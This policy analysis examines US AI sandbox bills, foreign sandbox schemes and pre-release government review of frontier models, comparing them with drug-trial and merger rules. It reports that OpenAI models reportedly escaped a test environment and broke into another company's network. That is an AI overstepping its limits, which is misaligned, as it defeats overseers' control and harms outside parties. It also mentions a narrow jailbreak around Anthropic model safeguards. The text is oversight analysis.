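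The absence of harm in a sandbox is also weak evidence that a rule is unnecessary. Suppose a rule prevents an injury that would otherwise happen to one customer in 10,000. If 5,000 people use the product during the waiver, there is a 61% chance that none of them is injured. The director could report no injuries, Congress could repeal the rule, and about 1,000 people would be injured once the product had ten million users. To guard against this, the director could state how many users a waiver would need before the absence of harm would be meaningful evidence against the rule.

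The bill has not left the Senate Commerce Committee, even though Cruz chairs it and Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, suggests that he may be the Senate's most influential policymaker on AI. PolicySoup's *SANDBOX Act* page lists no committee activity on the bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, although Cruz or another senator could reintroduce it.

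### An application that nobody reviews

Suppose the trucking company applies to let its monitored drivers drive 14 hours instead of the usual limit of 11. The White House office forwards the application to the truck safety agency, where two analysts already have 20 other applications to review. To judge this one properly, they would need crash data, advice from sleep researchers and an independent test of whether the monitor works at night. By day 60 they have started none of this. The agency does not ask for an extension, and day 90 passes without a decision.

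Under the bill, the director must now presume that the agency does not object, and "may proceed with the application". The word "may" allows the director to wait for the analysts, so approval is not quite automatic. But the director has no duty to test the monitor, and the head of a programme meant to encourage AI has little reason to delay an application that nobody has opposed.

The missing decision also weakens later safeguards. The company's written agreement must describe how it will reduce the risks in the agency's record of its decision, and its public warning must mention the same risks. If the agency does not decide within 90 days, there is no record, so the agreement and the warning might not mention tired drivers. The agency's head is supposed to be a party to the agreement, which may give the agency a last chance to insist on conditions, but the bill does not settle what happens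 if the head refuses to sign.

When the agency misses its deadline, the burden of proof moves from the company to the agency and the public, although nobody has examined the evidence. The company first had to argue that the benefits outweighed the risks, but now the waiver can go ahead without anyone accepting that argument. If the analysts later find that the monitor fails at night, they have to persuade the director that the company has broken its agreement, or wait up to two years and argue that circumstances have changed. Someone hit by one of the trucks can sue, but must prove the case after the injury.

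Going to court might not help much either. The bill lists decisions that count as final for judicial review, including a refusal and the renewal of a waiver. An agency's silence is not on the list, though a judge might still accept a challenge under general administrative law.

Paperwork requirements make an overloaded agency less likely to respond to a waiver application. The agency must write down the risks and safeguards to approve a waiver, and must write even more to refuse one. Its easiest course is to do nothing, which lets the waiver proceed. If it can properly review ten applications in 90 days and receives 25, the other 15 could go through unexamined. That share would grow as the programme attracted more applications.

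In the starting case of the review-time model, releasing the product immediately has an expected loss of 300c, where c is the loss from one day's delay. Leaving it untouched in a queue for 90 days and then releasing it raises the expected loss to 390c, because the public bears the delay and gets no testing in return. The best review has an expected loss of 99c.

Refusing waivers by default when an agency misses its deadline would keep dangerous products from being approved through delay, but an agency could then block useful products by ignoring them. A better rule would let minor waivers take effect if the agency hasn't decided by the deadline, and require an explicit decision wherever a mistake could injure people. If the agency missed the deadline for one of those decisions, it could be required to explain the delay publicly and set a new date. These measures would do little good unless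 the agency had enough reviewers.

### Automatic approval at financial regulators

Another Senate bill goes further by treating a regulator's silence as approval. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), which would require financial regulators to set up AI innovation labs. A bank or other regulated firm could propose its own way of meeting a rule while it tested an AI product. The regulator would have 120 days to decide and could extend that by another 120. If it had still not decided by then, the application would "automatically be deemed approved and effective". The bill does not cover cases where a regulator misses the first deadline without claiming the extension.

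In other respects, the bill is more careful than the SANDBOX Act. An applicant would have to show that its project more likely than not meets the bill's standards, which include posing no systemic risk to the financial system, and propose an end date and limits on the project's size. Regulators could still act against fraud and unsafe banking practices, and could ask a court to stop a project that put consumers in immediate danger. But if a regulator missed its deadline, it could not tighten the limits the firm had proposed. The yearly reports could not name the firms taking part, so outsiders would find it hard to connect complaints with waivers.

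In July 2026 Senate Republicans added AI innovation labs to the CLARITY Act, a large cryptocurrency bill. The U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026) lists labs at six regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The summary does not mention a default outcome if a regulator misses a deadline. Firms could apply starting one year after enactment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026).

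Seventy-eight organisations, including Public Citizen and the American Civil Liberties Union, asked senators to remove the labs. In their letter, Americans for Financial Reform's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026), they point out that financial firms already use AI under existing law, for tasks from customer service to lending decisions. They fear that waivers would leave people with little redress if an AI system discriminated against them or wrongly froze their account. They also describe the labs as free of supervision and enforcement, but this overstates the case against the 2025 version, which kept powers over fraud and unsafe practices. Their point about existing use is stronger, because if banks can already deploy AI lawfully, supporters of the labs need to name the rules that block a useful product.

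The CLARITY Act failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September 2026, receiving 49 of the 60 votes it needed, with 50 against (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The labs were a small part of a bill that many opposed for other reasons, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support the labs have. The bill was still pending in mid-November (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026).

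### Sandboxes in Europe, Britain, Utah and Texas

The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies mainly on supervision and advice. Article 57 requires each member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to extend it by a year. In a sandbox, a firm and the national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing an AI system before it goes on sale. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the firm can use as evidence that its system complies with the Act.

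The firm stays liable for any harm to other people, but it does not face fines under the Act for breaches during the test if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that the firm can't reduce. Under the SANDBOX Act, by contrast, a firm that kept to its agreement could keep its waiver even after a new danger appeared.

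Article 58 gives authorities three months to answer a sandbox application and makes access generally free for small firms. Article 59 relaxes a privacy rule by letting developers reuse personal data collected for another purpose, if the AI system serves an important public interest, such as health, and anonymous data would not be enough. Developers must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards.

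Europe also allows approval by silence. Article 60 covers tests of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the firm can treat its testing plan as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. This deadline is much shorter than the American ones, but limits on the tests reduce the harm from a mistaken approval. A test can last up to six months, with one possible extension of the same length. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

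Britain's medicines regulator launched the AI Airlock in 2024 to study AI medical devices that existing rules fit poorly. It works with developers and the health service on a small number of products, and the Regulatory Innovation Office has funded part of the work. Taking part does not exempt a product from the law or count as approval. The AI Growth Lab, which the British government proposed in October 2025, would let firms test AI products with some rules relaxed. Ministers asked for views on whether central government or individual regulators should run it. They promised not to lift protections for consumers, workers' rights, safety or intellectual property.

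Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates an agreement with each firm under a 2024 state law. The agreement can reduce fines, give the firm time to correct a breach before facing a penalty, or require it to compensate users. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 lets firms test AI for up to three years without some state licences or authorisations, if the state's technology department and the agency responsible for the waived rule both approve. State officials then can't punish the firm for breaking that rule, but they can't waive the law's own bans, such as its ban on AI that encourages people to harm themselves.

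| Scheme | Who decides, and by when | What changes for the firm | Reporting | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act (US, proposed) | Federal agency in 90 days, or 120 with an extension; White House office on appeal | Waiver of almost any agency rule | Incidents within 72 hours, plus regular reports | Two years, renewable to ten |
| AI innovation labs (US, 2025 bill) | Financial regulator in 120 days, or 240 with an extension | Its own way of meeting a financial rule | Yearly reports without firms' names | At least one year |
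| EU sandboxes | National authority in three months | Advice, and no fines under the AI Act for good-faith breaches | Exit report for each firm, yearly report by the authority | As long as the project needs |
| AI Airlock (UK) | Medicines regulator, which selects a group for each round | Advice and joint testing | Published findings | One round |
| AI Growth Lab (UK, proposed) | Government or sector regulators | Some rules relaxed | Not settled | Limited period |
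| Utah | State AI office | Lower penalties or time to correct a breach | Set in the agreement | One year, with one extension |
| Texas | State technology department and the agency concerned | Waiver of some state rules and licences | Quarterly | Three years, extendable for good cause |

### What regulators have learned so far

Few firms have taken part. Spain, which started before the EU required it to, chose 12 high-risk AI systems for its sandbox in 2025. The AI Airlock selected five products for its first round and seven for its second. Utah had announced a handful of agreements by early 2026. Regulators can find unclear rules with this few participants, but they would need far more to estimate how often AI products cause harm.

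Spain used its pilot to write compliance guides for other firms. In Britain, one Airlock product drafts part of a radiology report, which raised the question of how to notice when the software invents or leaves out a finding. A regulator that has worked through such a problem once should review the next product faster and more thoroughly.

Utah has the clearest case of a sandbox that led to a new law. Its AI office studied mental health chatbots and made an agreement with ElizaChat, which was developing one for teenagers. In 2025 the state passed a law that requires such chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' health information. Critics of sandboxes tend to overlook this added protection.

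A later agreement in Utah carries more risk to patients. Since early 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for people with long-term illnesses, without a doctor approving each one. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the programme excludes some risky drugs. This could help people who run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment. But an error that harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 78% chance of harming nobody in the first 250. The early check can reveal common faults, but doctors would have to keep reviewing a sample to find rare ones.

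### The record of financial sandboxes

Financial sandboxes have existed for longer than AI sandboxes, so there is better evidence of how they affect firms. In research for the Bank for International Settlements, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that the capital firms raised rose by 15% after they entered the FCA's sandbox, relative to firms that had not entered, and that they were 50% more likely to raise any. The researchers suggest that the sandbox reassured investors about the firm and how regulators would treat it.

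The FCA picks its participants, so some of them would probably have done well anyway. The study reduces this problem by comparing firms that had entered with firms that had yet to enter, since they entered in groups at different times. It can't remove the problem entirely, because a firm may apply when it is about to grow.

Evidence on firms' survival is encouraging but more limited. In a 2017 review, the FCA reported that about 90% of the firms in the first group that had finished testing were going on to a wider launch. This figure measures early progress rather than long-term survival, and the review had no comparison group.

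Much less is known about how customers fared. The FCA limited the number of people in each test and often required firms to have a plan for compensating them, which should have kept any losses small. But researchers have mostly studied how much money the firms raised, and have not produced a comparable estimate of how many customers lost money, received a bad product or failed to get compensation. An absence of scandals is mildly reassuring about small supervised tests, but it would be weak evidence for the safety of a ten-year waiver with no limit on the number of customers.

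Customers may think a product is safe because it is in a sandbox, when it is still being tested. In 2020, for example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave Payactiv, which lets workers draw their wages early, temporary protection from liability under a lending law. Two years later the bureau warned that the company had wrongly suggested that the bureau endorsed its product, and then ended the protection at Payactiv's request.

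### Small firms, learning and political favours

Supporters of waivers argue that some rules were written for a world without AI and now block useful products. Where a rule requires a licensed professional to approve a routine step, for instance, the only way to learn whether software would do it as well is to try it, and a supervised test is safer than waiting for firms to break the rule quietly. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the SANDBOX Act to clinical trials for regulations that would show which rules protect consumers and which only slow innovation.

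A clinical trial is a good standard for the SANDBOX Act, but the bill falls short of it. A trial has a control group, a planned number of participants and a measure of success that the researchers choose beforehand. The bill requires none of these, and the firm with the waiver reports on its own benefits. An agency could run something closer to a trial by waiving a rule for some of a firm's customers or sites, chosen at random, and comparing the results.

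Small firms may also gain the most, because they have less money to spend on lawyers or to last through a long wait. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework*, a group representing AI companies welcomed the flexibility and the chance to work with regulators. The FCA evidence supports this argument, although it comes from a scheme that controlled its tests much more closely. The SANDBOX Act has no size limit and reserves no places for small firms. A large company could file dozens of applications and use up the time agencies need for everyone else's.

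J.B. Branch of Public Citizen objected that "Public safety should never be made optional" (reported in The American Prospect). Taken literally, this would rule out any waiver of a safety rule, even for a product safer than the one it replaces. Other critics make narrower objections that are harder to answer. The Writers Guild of America (2025) argues that ten years is far longer than a pilot could need. Utah allows about two years and Texas normally allows three, so supporters of the bill would have to explain what firms could learn in the next seven years that they couldn't learn in the first three.

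Goodwin warns in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that exemptions for individual businesses let the White House hand out political favours. The FDA's priority vouchers give some reason to worry, since many went to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. Under the bill, the director could also create waivers open to every qualifying firm, which would reduce favouritism but expose many more people to the effects of a mistake.

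Some of the criticism comes from people who support sandboxes. In *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, written for a taxpayers' group that favours lighter regulation, Nabil (2025) thinks sandboxes can work if they are meant to help agencies write better rules. He objects that the bill concentrates power in the White House, focuses too narrowly on jobs and allows waivers that are too broad and too long. The yearly list to Congress would pass on some lessons, but only about which rules to loosen. A sandbox built for learning would also report where a rule had prevented harm or needed to be stricter, as Utah did with chatbots.

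### Whether a sandbox can reach a frontier model

These schemes cover products that use AI in a regulated activity, such as lending money, driving trucks or renewing prescriptions. None of them determines whether a developer may release a frontier model. The EU's sandboxes are for AI systems, and the AI Act places separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Governments' access to models before release depends on other arrangements, which are voluntary in the United States.

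The SANDBOX Act does not mention frontier models, and no federal rule currently requires developers to get approval before releasing one. But the Act's definition of a waivable rule would cover new rules as well as existing ones. If Congress later told an agency to write rules for testing frontier models, a developer could apply for a waiver from them, and the agency would have 90 days to object. The Act's narrow definition of a health and safety risk would matter most here, because the gravest dangers from a frontier model may be unlikely in any one year. Congress could prevent such waivers by excluding rules on catastrophic risk from the programme.

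A waiver for an AI product can also become outdated when the product's underlying model changes. A firm might receive a two-year waiver for a medical assistant and replace its model several times before the waiver ends. The agency would have judged the first version, and the bill does not require the firm to reapply when it changes models. Boeing's expansion of MCAS created the same kind of gap between the system regulators had considered and the one that flew. A waiver agreement could close this gap for AI products by requiring the firm to report each model change and repeat the important safety tests before customers use the new model.

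## Review windows for frontier AI models

Sandboxes don't cover frontier models, but since June 2026 the US government has asked developers to show it their most capable models shortly before release. Testers have a limited number of days to review a model, after which the developer can release it unless officials find another legal power to stop it.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop a classified benchmark of how well a model can carry out or defend against cyberattacks, and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach that level after consulting other officials.

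A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order says operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get better cyber defences, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital with early access could find and fix its own weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. Early access for partners is the best idea in the order, because they get some of the model's benefits while the public is still waiting.

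The window ends when partners receive the model, so government testers may have longer than 30 days before a general release. But "up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that offered five days would still comply with the order. The FDA's review clock starts when a company applies, whereas this window is counted back from a date that the developer chooses. If the developer hands over the model late and keeps its release date, the testers have that much less time.

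Review under the order is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer cannot use it to demand a decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to identify the risks. The order does not shorten any review or provide new funding, so the number of testers depends on what agencies can spare from their existing budgets.

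The criteria are narrow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training their models to pass it and attackers from learning which skills worry the government most, but it also prevents outside experts from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

### From 90 days to 30

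A May draft of the order would have given the government 90 days to review a frontier model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order Trump signed set the window at 30 days, and nothing in it connects that number to the time any particular test takes. Congress has since considered windows of 21 and 45 days.

The review-time model shows how much harm each side would have to expect from a missed fault to justify its preferred review length. The table keeps the earlier assumptions that one product in ten has a serious fault and that testers need 30 days on average to find it. The last column gives the harm from a missed fault that would make each length the best choice.

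| Length | Where it comes from | Chance of clearing a faulty product | Harm that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Some in the industry | 6.3% | 480 days of delay |
| 21 days | Senator Warner's July bill | 5.0% | 600 days |
| 30 days | The signed order | 3.7% | 820 days |
| 45 days | Senator Warner's later bill | 2.2% | 1,340 days |
| 90 days | The May draft | 0.5% | 6,000 days |

Someone who thinks a missed fault in a frontier model is about as bad as 16 months without the model should want a 14-day review, while someone who thinks it is as bad as 16 years without the model should want 90 days. Developers and security officials could easily disagree by that much, because nobody has measured either harm. They may also disagree about how much testers find in a day, which matters just as much and which the order does not address.

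### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, a power the order doesn't mention, to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including foreign employees working inside the United States. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

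Anthropic had released the models only days earlier. They share the same underlying design, but Fable 5 has filters that block answers in dangerous areas such as cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 goes to vetted organisations with some of those filters removed. The government at first gave no public reason beyond national security. According to Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), later accounts described the problem as a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that works only for certain requests.

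Anthropic said that US government testers, the UK AI Security Institute and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking these models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request (Quartz, 2026). A narrow jailbreak doesn't contradict that result, but it does show that a worrying fault can turn up within days of release even after government testing, so a review window can't replace a power to act later.

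On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. Mythos 5 was unavailable to those partners for 14 days and to its other users for about 19.

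Anthropic also made four commitments to work more closely with the government, beginning with pre-release access and evaluation, according to GovConWire. Other developers could see that if they released a model without satisfying officials, they might have to withdraw it overnight. The order's review is legally voluntary, but developers now have a strong practical reason to accept it.

Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, wrote to the administration in August about these events. They accepted that the administration might have been responding to a real danger, but objected that it had no public standard for restricting a model, no timetable for decisions and no clear way to appeal. They also warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice, noting that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension.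 That rise could have had many causes, but the senators' more general point is sound, because a hospital or a bank can't build its work around a model that the government may withdraw within hours.

The public evidence is not enough to tell whether the shutdown prevented a serious attack or only kept a useful product from its customers. The government has not published what the jailbreak let people do. But the government's method was clumsy, because a rule aimed at foreign nationals also took the models away from Americans. A power to suspend only the dangerous functions would have disrupted users much less.

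### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

The government was involved earlier in the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed officials its plans and what the model could do before beginning a limited preview for a small group of partners on 26 June. The administration approved these first customers, although OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that their participation "has been shared with the government". The model became generally available on 9 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026). Most users therefore got access 13 days after the first partners. The full delay may have been longer, since Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that OpenAI had already postponed the launch over the government's concerns about cybersecurity.

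OpenAI cooperated but argued that this should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and network defenders. Its own tests partly support that complaint. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the test conditions. OpenAI judged it better at helping people find and fix weaknesses than at carrying out attacks from start to finish. If that judgement was right, some of those 13 days delayed defenders needlessly.

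OpenAI also had reasons to go slowly. It acknowledged that its benchmarks could not cover every way people might combine the model with other tools, and it used the preview to find out whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work as well as misuse. A small release can test this better than a laboratory can, and it exposes fewer people to a mistake than a full release would.

The preview was much less disruptive than the Anthropic shutdown. Most customers had to wait for the new model, but none lost a product they already relied on. Still, the government improvised the rules. It had announced a plan to evaluate new models without settling how the plan would work, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

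### The framework that the White House did not publish

The framework was supposed to replace this improvisation. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the agencies had until 1 August to finish it, and on 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but did not describe its contents. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House also kept the framework itself from the public, although it is unclassified and three leading developers had reviewed a draft.

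The policy would exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). These models were less capable than the best American ones in August, so the exemption would let reviewers concentrate on the strongest systems. It is still a strange long-term choice, because no developer can switch off a model whose weights are published, as Anthropic could with Fable 5 within hours. If an open-weight model ever reached the NSA's threshold, the case for testing it before release would be stronger than for a model that stays on the developer's own computers.

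Critics soon sued federal agencies over the secrecy of the framework, as Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models it covers.

That is a fair description of what happened in June, when two leading developers waited for officials before giving the public full access. But a proper licensing system would publish its criteria, set a date for each decision and let a refused applicant appeal. The improvised process gave the government much of a licensing agency's power without those protections. Firms don't know what evidence would be enough, and the public has no way to judge whether officials asked for too much or too little.

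Secrecy also complicates international cooperation. Both governments had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but in September the US government asked that its own testers see new models before the UK's AI Security Institute did. If the American testers used most of the 30 days and the developer kept its release date, the British would have little time left. If the developer delayed the release instead, consecutive reviews would take longer than simultaneous ones. Giving both teams access at the same time would avoid both problems, and each team might find faults that the other missed.

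### Bills that would make access compulsory

Warner has proposed two versions of a compulsory review window. His Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, unveiled on 21 July, would give the NSA access at least 21 days before a covered model goes on the market. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that developers would have to supply the model's weights and the software needed to run it. A team with the weights can run the model on its own machines and examine its internal workings, so 21 days with them could be more useful than 30 days of sending the model questions through the developer's website. The government would also hold copies of the weights, which hostile states would want to steal.

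The bill covers a wider range of dangers than the order. The text from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the country's economic security, or public health and safety. Including models that could be modified matters because users can sometimes train a harmless-looking model to do something its developer never intended. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, would develop the tests that determine which models are covered.

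Under this bill, the NSA would offer guidance, but it could not block a model, and a developer would not have to fix the problems the NSA found. A developer that refused access could be fined at least $100,000 a day, after a week's notice from the attorney general. A year of minimum fines would total $36.5 million, which a leading developer might well prefer to pay if it expected the tests to cause trouble. The bill has no rule for tests that are unfinished by day 21, and the developer could release the model anyway.

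Warner's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would provide access at least 45 days before release. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can stop. Ted Cruz, the sponsor of the SANDBOX Act, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). His objection blocked quick passage without a vote on the bill, so it is weak evidence of how many senators would support a 45-day window.

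The White House reached its own accord on frontier AI the same day. An accord can get results sooner than a bill, which one senator can delay. But it can't create fines or give an agency a new legal power to hold a model, and a later administration could abandon it.

Other proposals would give the government more power. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 would put the Energy Department in charge of testing the most powerful systems and fine developers that did not comply at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, give developers a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), and override state AI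 laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers might welcome one strong regulator in place of many different state rules, but the exchange would be bad for the public if the federal power proved too hard to use.

Anthropic wrote a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under it, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would offer some protection against another sudden directive like the one Anthropic received in June. But testers with a few weeks of access are more likely to have a well-founded suspicion than proof of an imminent catastrophe. The government would therefore need the strongest evidence when it had the least time to collect it. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before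 Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a part of the draft that would override some state laws.

In the House, the FRONTIER Act instead calls for yearly independent audits of large developers and a public report on each new model's capabilities and risks, due no later than the model's release, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A yearly audit can examine how a company works in more depth than a short review of one model can, but it may come months before or after an important release. A newer House outline is dated 19 November 2026, about six weeks before the current Congress ends.

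Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026, and the bills among them are due to expire in January, as is the SANDBOX Act.

### Where the designs differ

The proposed review windows differ less in length than their supporters suggest. In the review-time model, doubling testers' productivity within a 30-day window reduces risk more than extending the window to 45 days. A bill that gave testers access to model weights, more staff or an early start could therefore reduce risk more than one that only added two weeks.

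They differ more in how they decide which models to test. Hawley's bill uses the scale of a system's training, which a developer knows in advance and can easily report, but smaller models can become dangerous as training methods improve. The order and the Secure AI Act base the decision on what a model can do. This is closer to the actual concern, but a model has to be tested to learn whether it needs review. The order lets developers ask whether a model needs review while it is still under development. A compulsory scheme would need an inexpensive first test for every plausible model, with the full review reserved for those that do well on it.

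Most of the designs also set the review window by counting back from release, but a model can do harm before then. According to Warner and the other senators, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and broke into another company's network. A window that opens 45 days before release might start too late for such a case. Developers would need to report a model when they first use it internally, or at least when it passes an agreed level of capability.

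The order and the Secure AI Act provide for testing but give no right to block a model. Anthropic's draft would leave blocking to a court, while the Senate negotiators wanted the government to have that power. These differences matter when a developer disputes a finding, or when the testers have run out of time and believe they are close to something serious. They matter little to a cooperative developer that fixes whatever the testers find.

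### What the rule for drug trials would add

American law has two 30-day rules that handle unfinished reviews better than the order does. One controls when a firm can first test an experimental drug on people. The firm sends the FDA its laboratory results, manufacturing data and trial plan. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial may begin.

The FDA can stop a proposed trial by ordering a clinical hold. For an early trial, the grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risk. The last ground is especially valuable because a firm gains nothing by leaving out an awkward result when the gap is itself a reason to stop the trial. The FDA can also suspend a trial that has already started, or hold only part of it, such as the highest dose.

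When the FDA places a hold on a trial, it has to explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the firm has answered every point, the agency has another 30 days to reply. The firm can't start or resume the trial until the FDA agrees.

An AI window with this rule would give testers a lawful way to say they had not seen enough. Suppose a developer supplied a model 30 days before release but withheld the version without safety filters, which testers needed to measure the model's real ability. The order would let the developer release the model anyway, whereas a hold rule would let the testers list the missing access and delay the release until they got it. A partial hold could also have switched off Fable 5's riskiest functions while other users kept using it to write and program.

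The June restrictions show why written reasons and time limits matter as well. Anthropic had to negotiate without a public standard or a deadline for an answer. Formal rules would have shown other developers what to avoid, though they might not have been quicker. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and the FDA can take longer than that just to explain a hold.

The drug rule allows a trial to begin by default, which is reasonable because an early trial usually involves a few dozen volunteers under medical supervision. The drug can't be sold until it passes a full review years later. A frontier model can reach millions of people on its first day. If silence is to count as permission for AI, it should cover only something similarly small, such as access for the trusted partners in the order, and general release should require a separate decision. Staging a release need not be slow,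 since GPT-5.6 went through roughly these stages and its preview lasted less than two weeks.

### What merger review would add

The other 30-day rule applies to large mergers. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the merging companies notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then normally wait 30 days before completing the deal. If the agency handling the case still has doubts, it can request more information. The companies must then wait until they have substantially complied, and usually another 30 days after that. An agency can make only one such request per deal, and does so in only a few per cent of cases.

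If the waiting period ends without a challenge, the companies can merge. The government has to go to court to stop them, as it would under Anthropic's draft. But unlike officials under the draft, merger officials can first extend the wait on their own authority while they gather evidence for court, and they don't have to show that a catastrophe is imminent.

For AI, the main benefit would be a longer review for the few models that need it. Suppose eight models in ten are modest updates with a 2% chance of a serious fault, and the other two are new designs with a 42% chance, so the average is still 10%. Reviewing every model for 69 days leaves a 1% chance of clearing a faulty one, at an expected cost of 99c, where c is the cost of a day's delay. Reviewing the updates for 30 days and the new designs for 112 lowers that chance to 0.8%, the expected cost to 70c, and the average review to 46 days.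 These figures hold only if testers can tell the two groups apart within the first 30 days, which they sometimes won't be able to do.

The merger rule would also give a developer a reason to hand over logs, test results and deeper access promptly, because slow answers would delay the model's release. Under the order, slow answers use up the testers' time, so a developer can gain by holding back.

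But copying the merger rule exactly would be a mistake. Companies often need months to answer a request for more information, and a developer might replace its model in that time. A request about an AI model should list the remaining tests and the access they require, and the extra time should have a limit that only a court or a senior official can extend. Otherwise, officials who fear blame could use requests to postpone decisions.

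The table compares the order and the Secure AI Act with the two older rules.

| Rule | When the time runs | What it covers | Power to extend or block | If the reviewer has not finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Models above a secret threshold for cyber ability | None in the order | Developer may release |
| Secure AI Act (proposed) | At least 21 days before the model goes on the market | Models that pose serious security, economic or health risks | Fines for refusing access, but no power to block | Developer may release |
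| Drug trials | 30 days after the FDA receives the application | Risks to trial participants | FDA can order a full or partial hold | Trial may begin |
| Merger review | Usually 30 days after notification | Harm to competition | One request extends the wait, and a court can block | Companies may merge |

All four rules let the firm proceed if the reviewer does nothing. The two older rules are safer because a reviewer who needs more time can get it before the deadline, by ordering a hold or asking for information. Letting the firm proceed by default would still be too weak for an open-weight release, because no later hold could undo it. A developer should need an explicit decision from the reviewer before publishing the weights of a model above the threshold.

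The president could improve the voluntary framework without Congress, for example by publishing it and starting the 30 days only when testers have full access. A binding hold or extension would need an Act of Congress, or at least a clearer legal basis than the order, which expressly creates no preclearance requirement.

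## What testers can find before a model is released

Review windows of 30 or 45 days are long enough for some tests of a frontier model but not for others. Computers can run hundreds of automated tests at once, but people have to build those tests, attack the model's safeguards and check surprising results. Studies with volunteers can take months.

### The steps of an evaluation

The table shows how much of each step testers can do before they receive the model. Once the setup works, they can run the capability, alignment and safeguard tests in parallel.

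| Step | What testers can prepare in advance | What takes calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Contracts, secure accounts | Fixing problems in the connection to the new model |
| Test setup | Tasks, simulated networks, human scores for comparison | Adapting the software to the new model |
| Drawing out best performance | Practice tasks, a choice of tools | Repeated trial and error |
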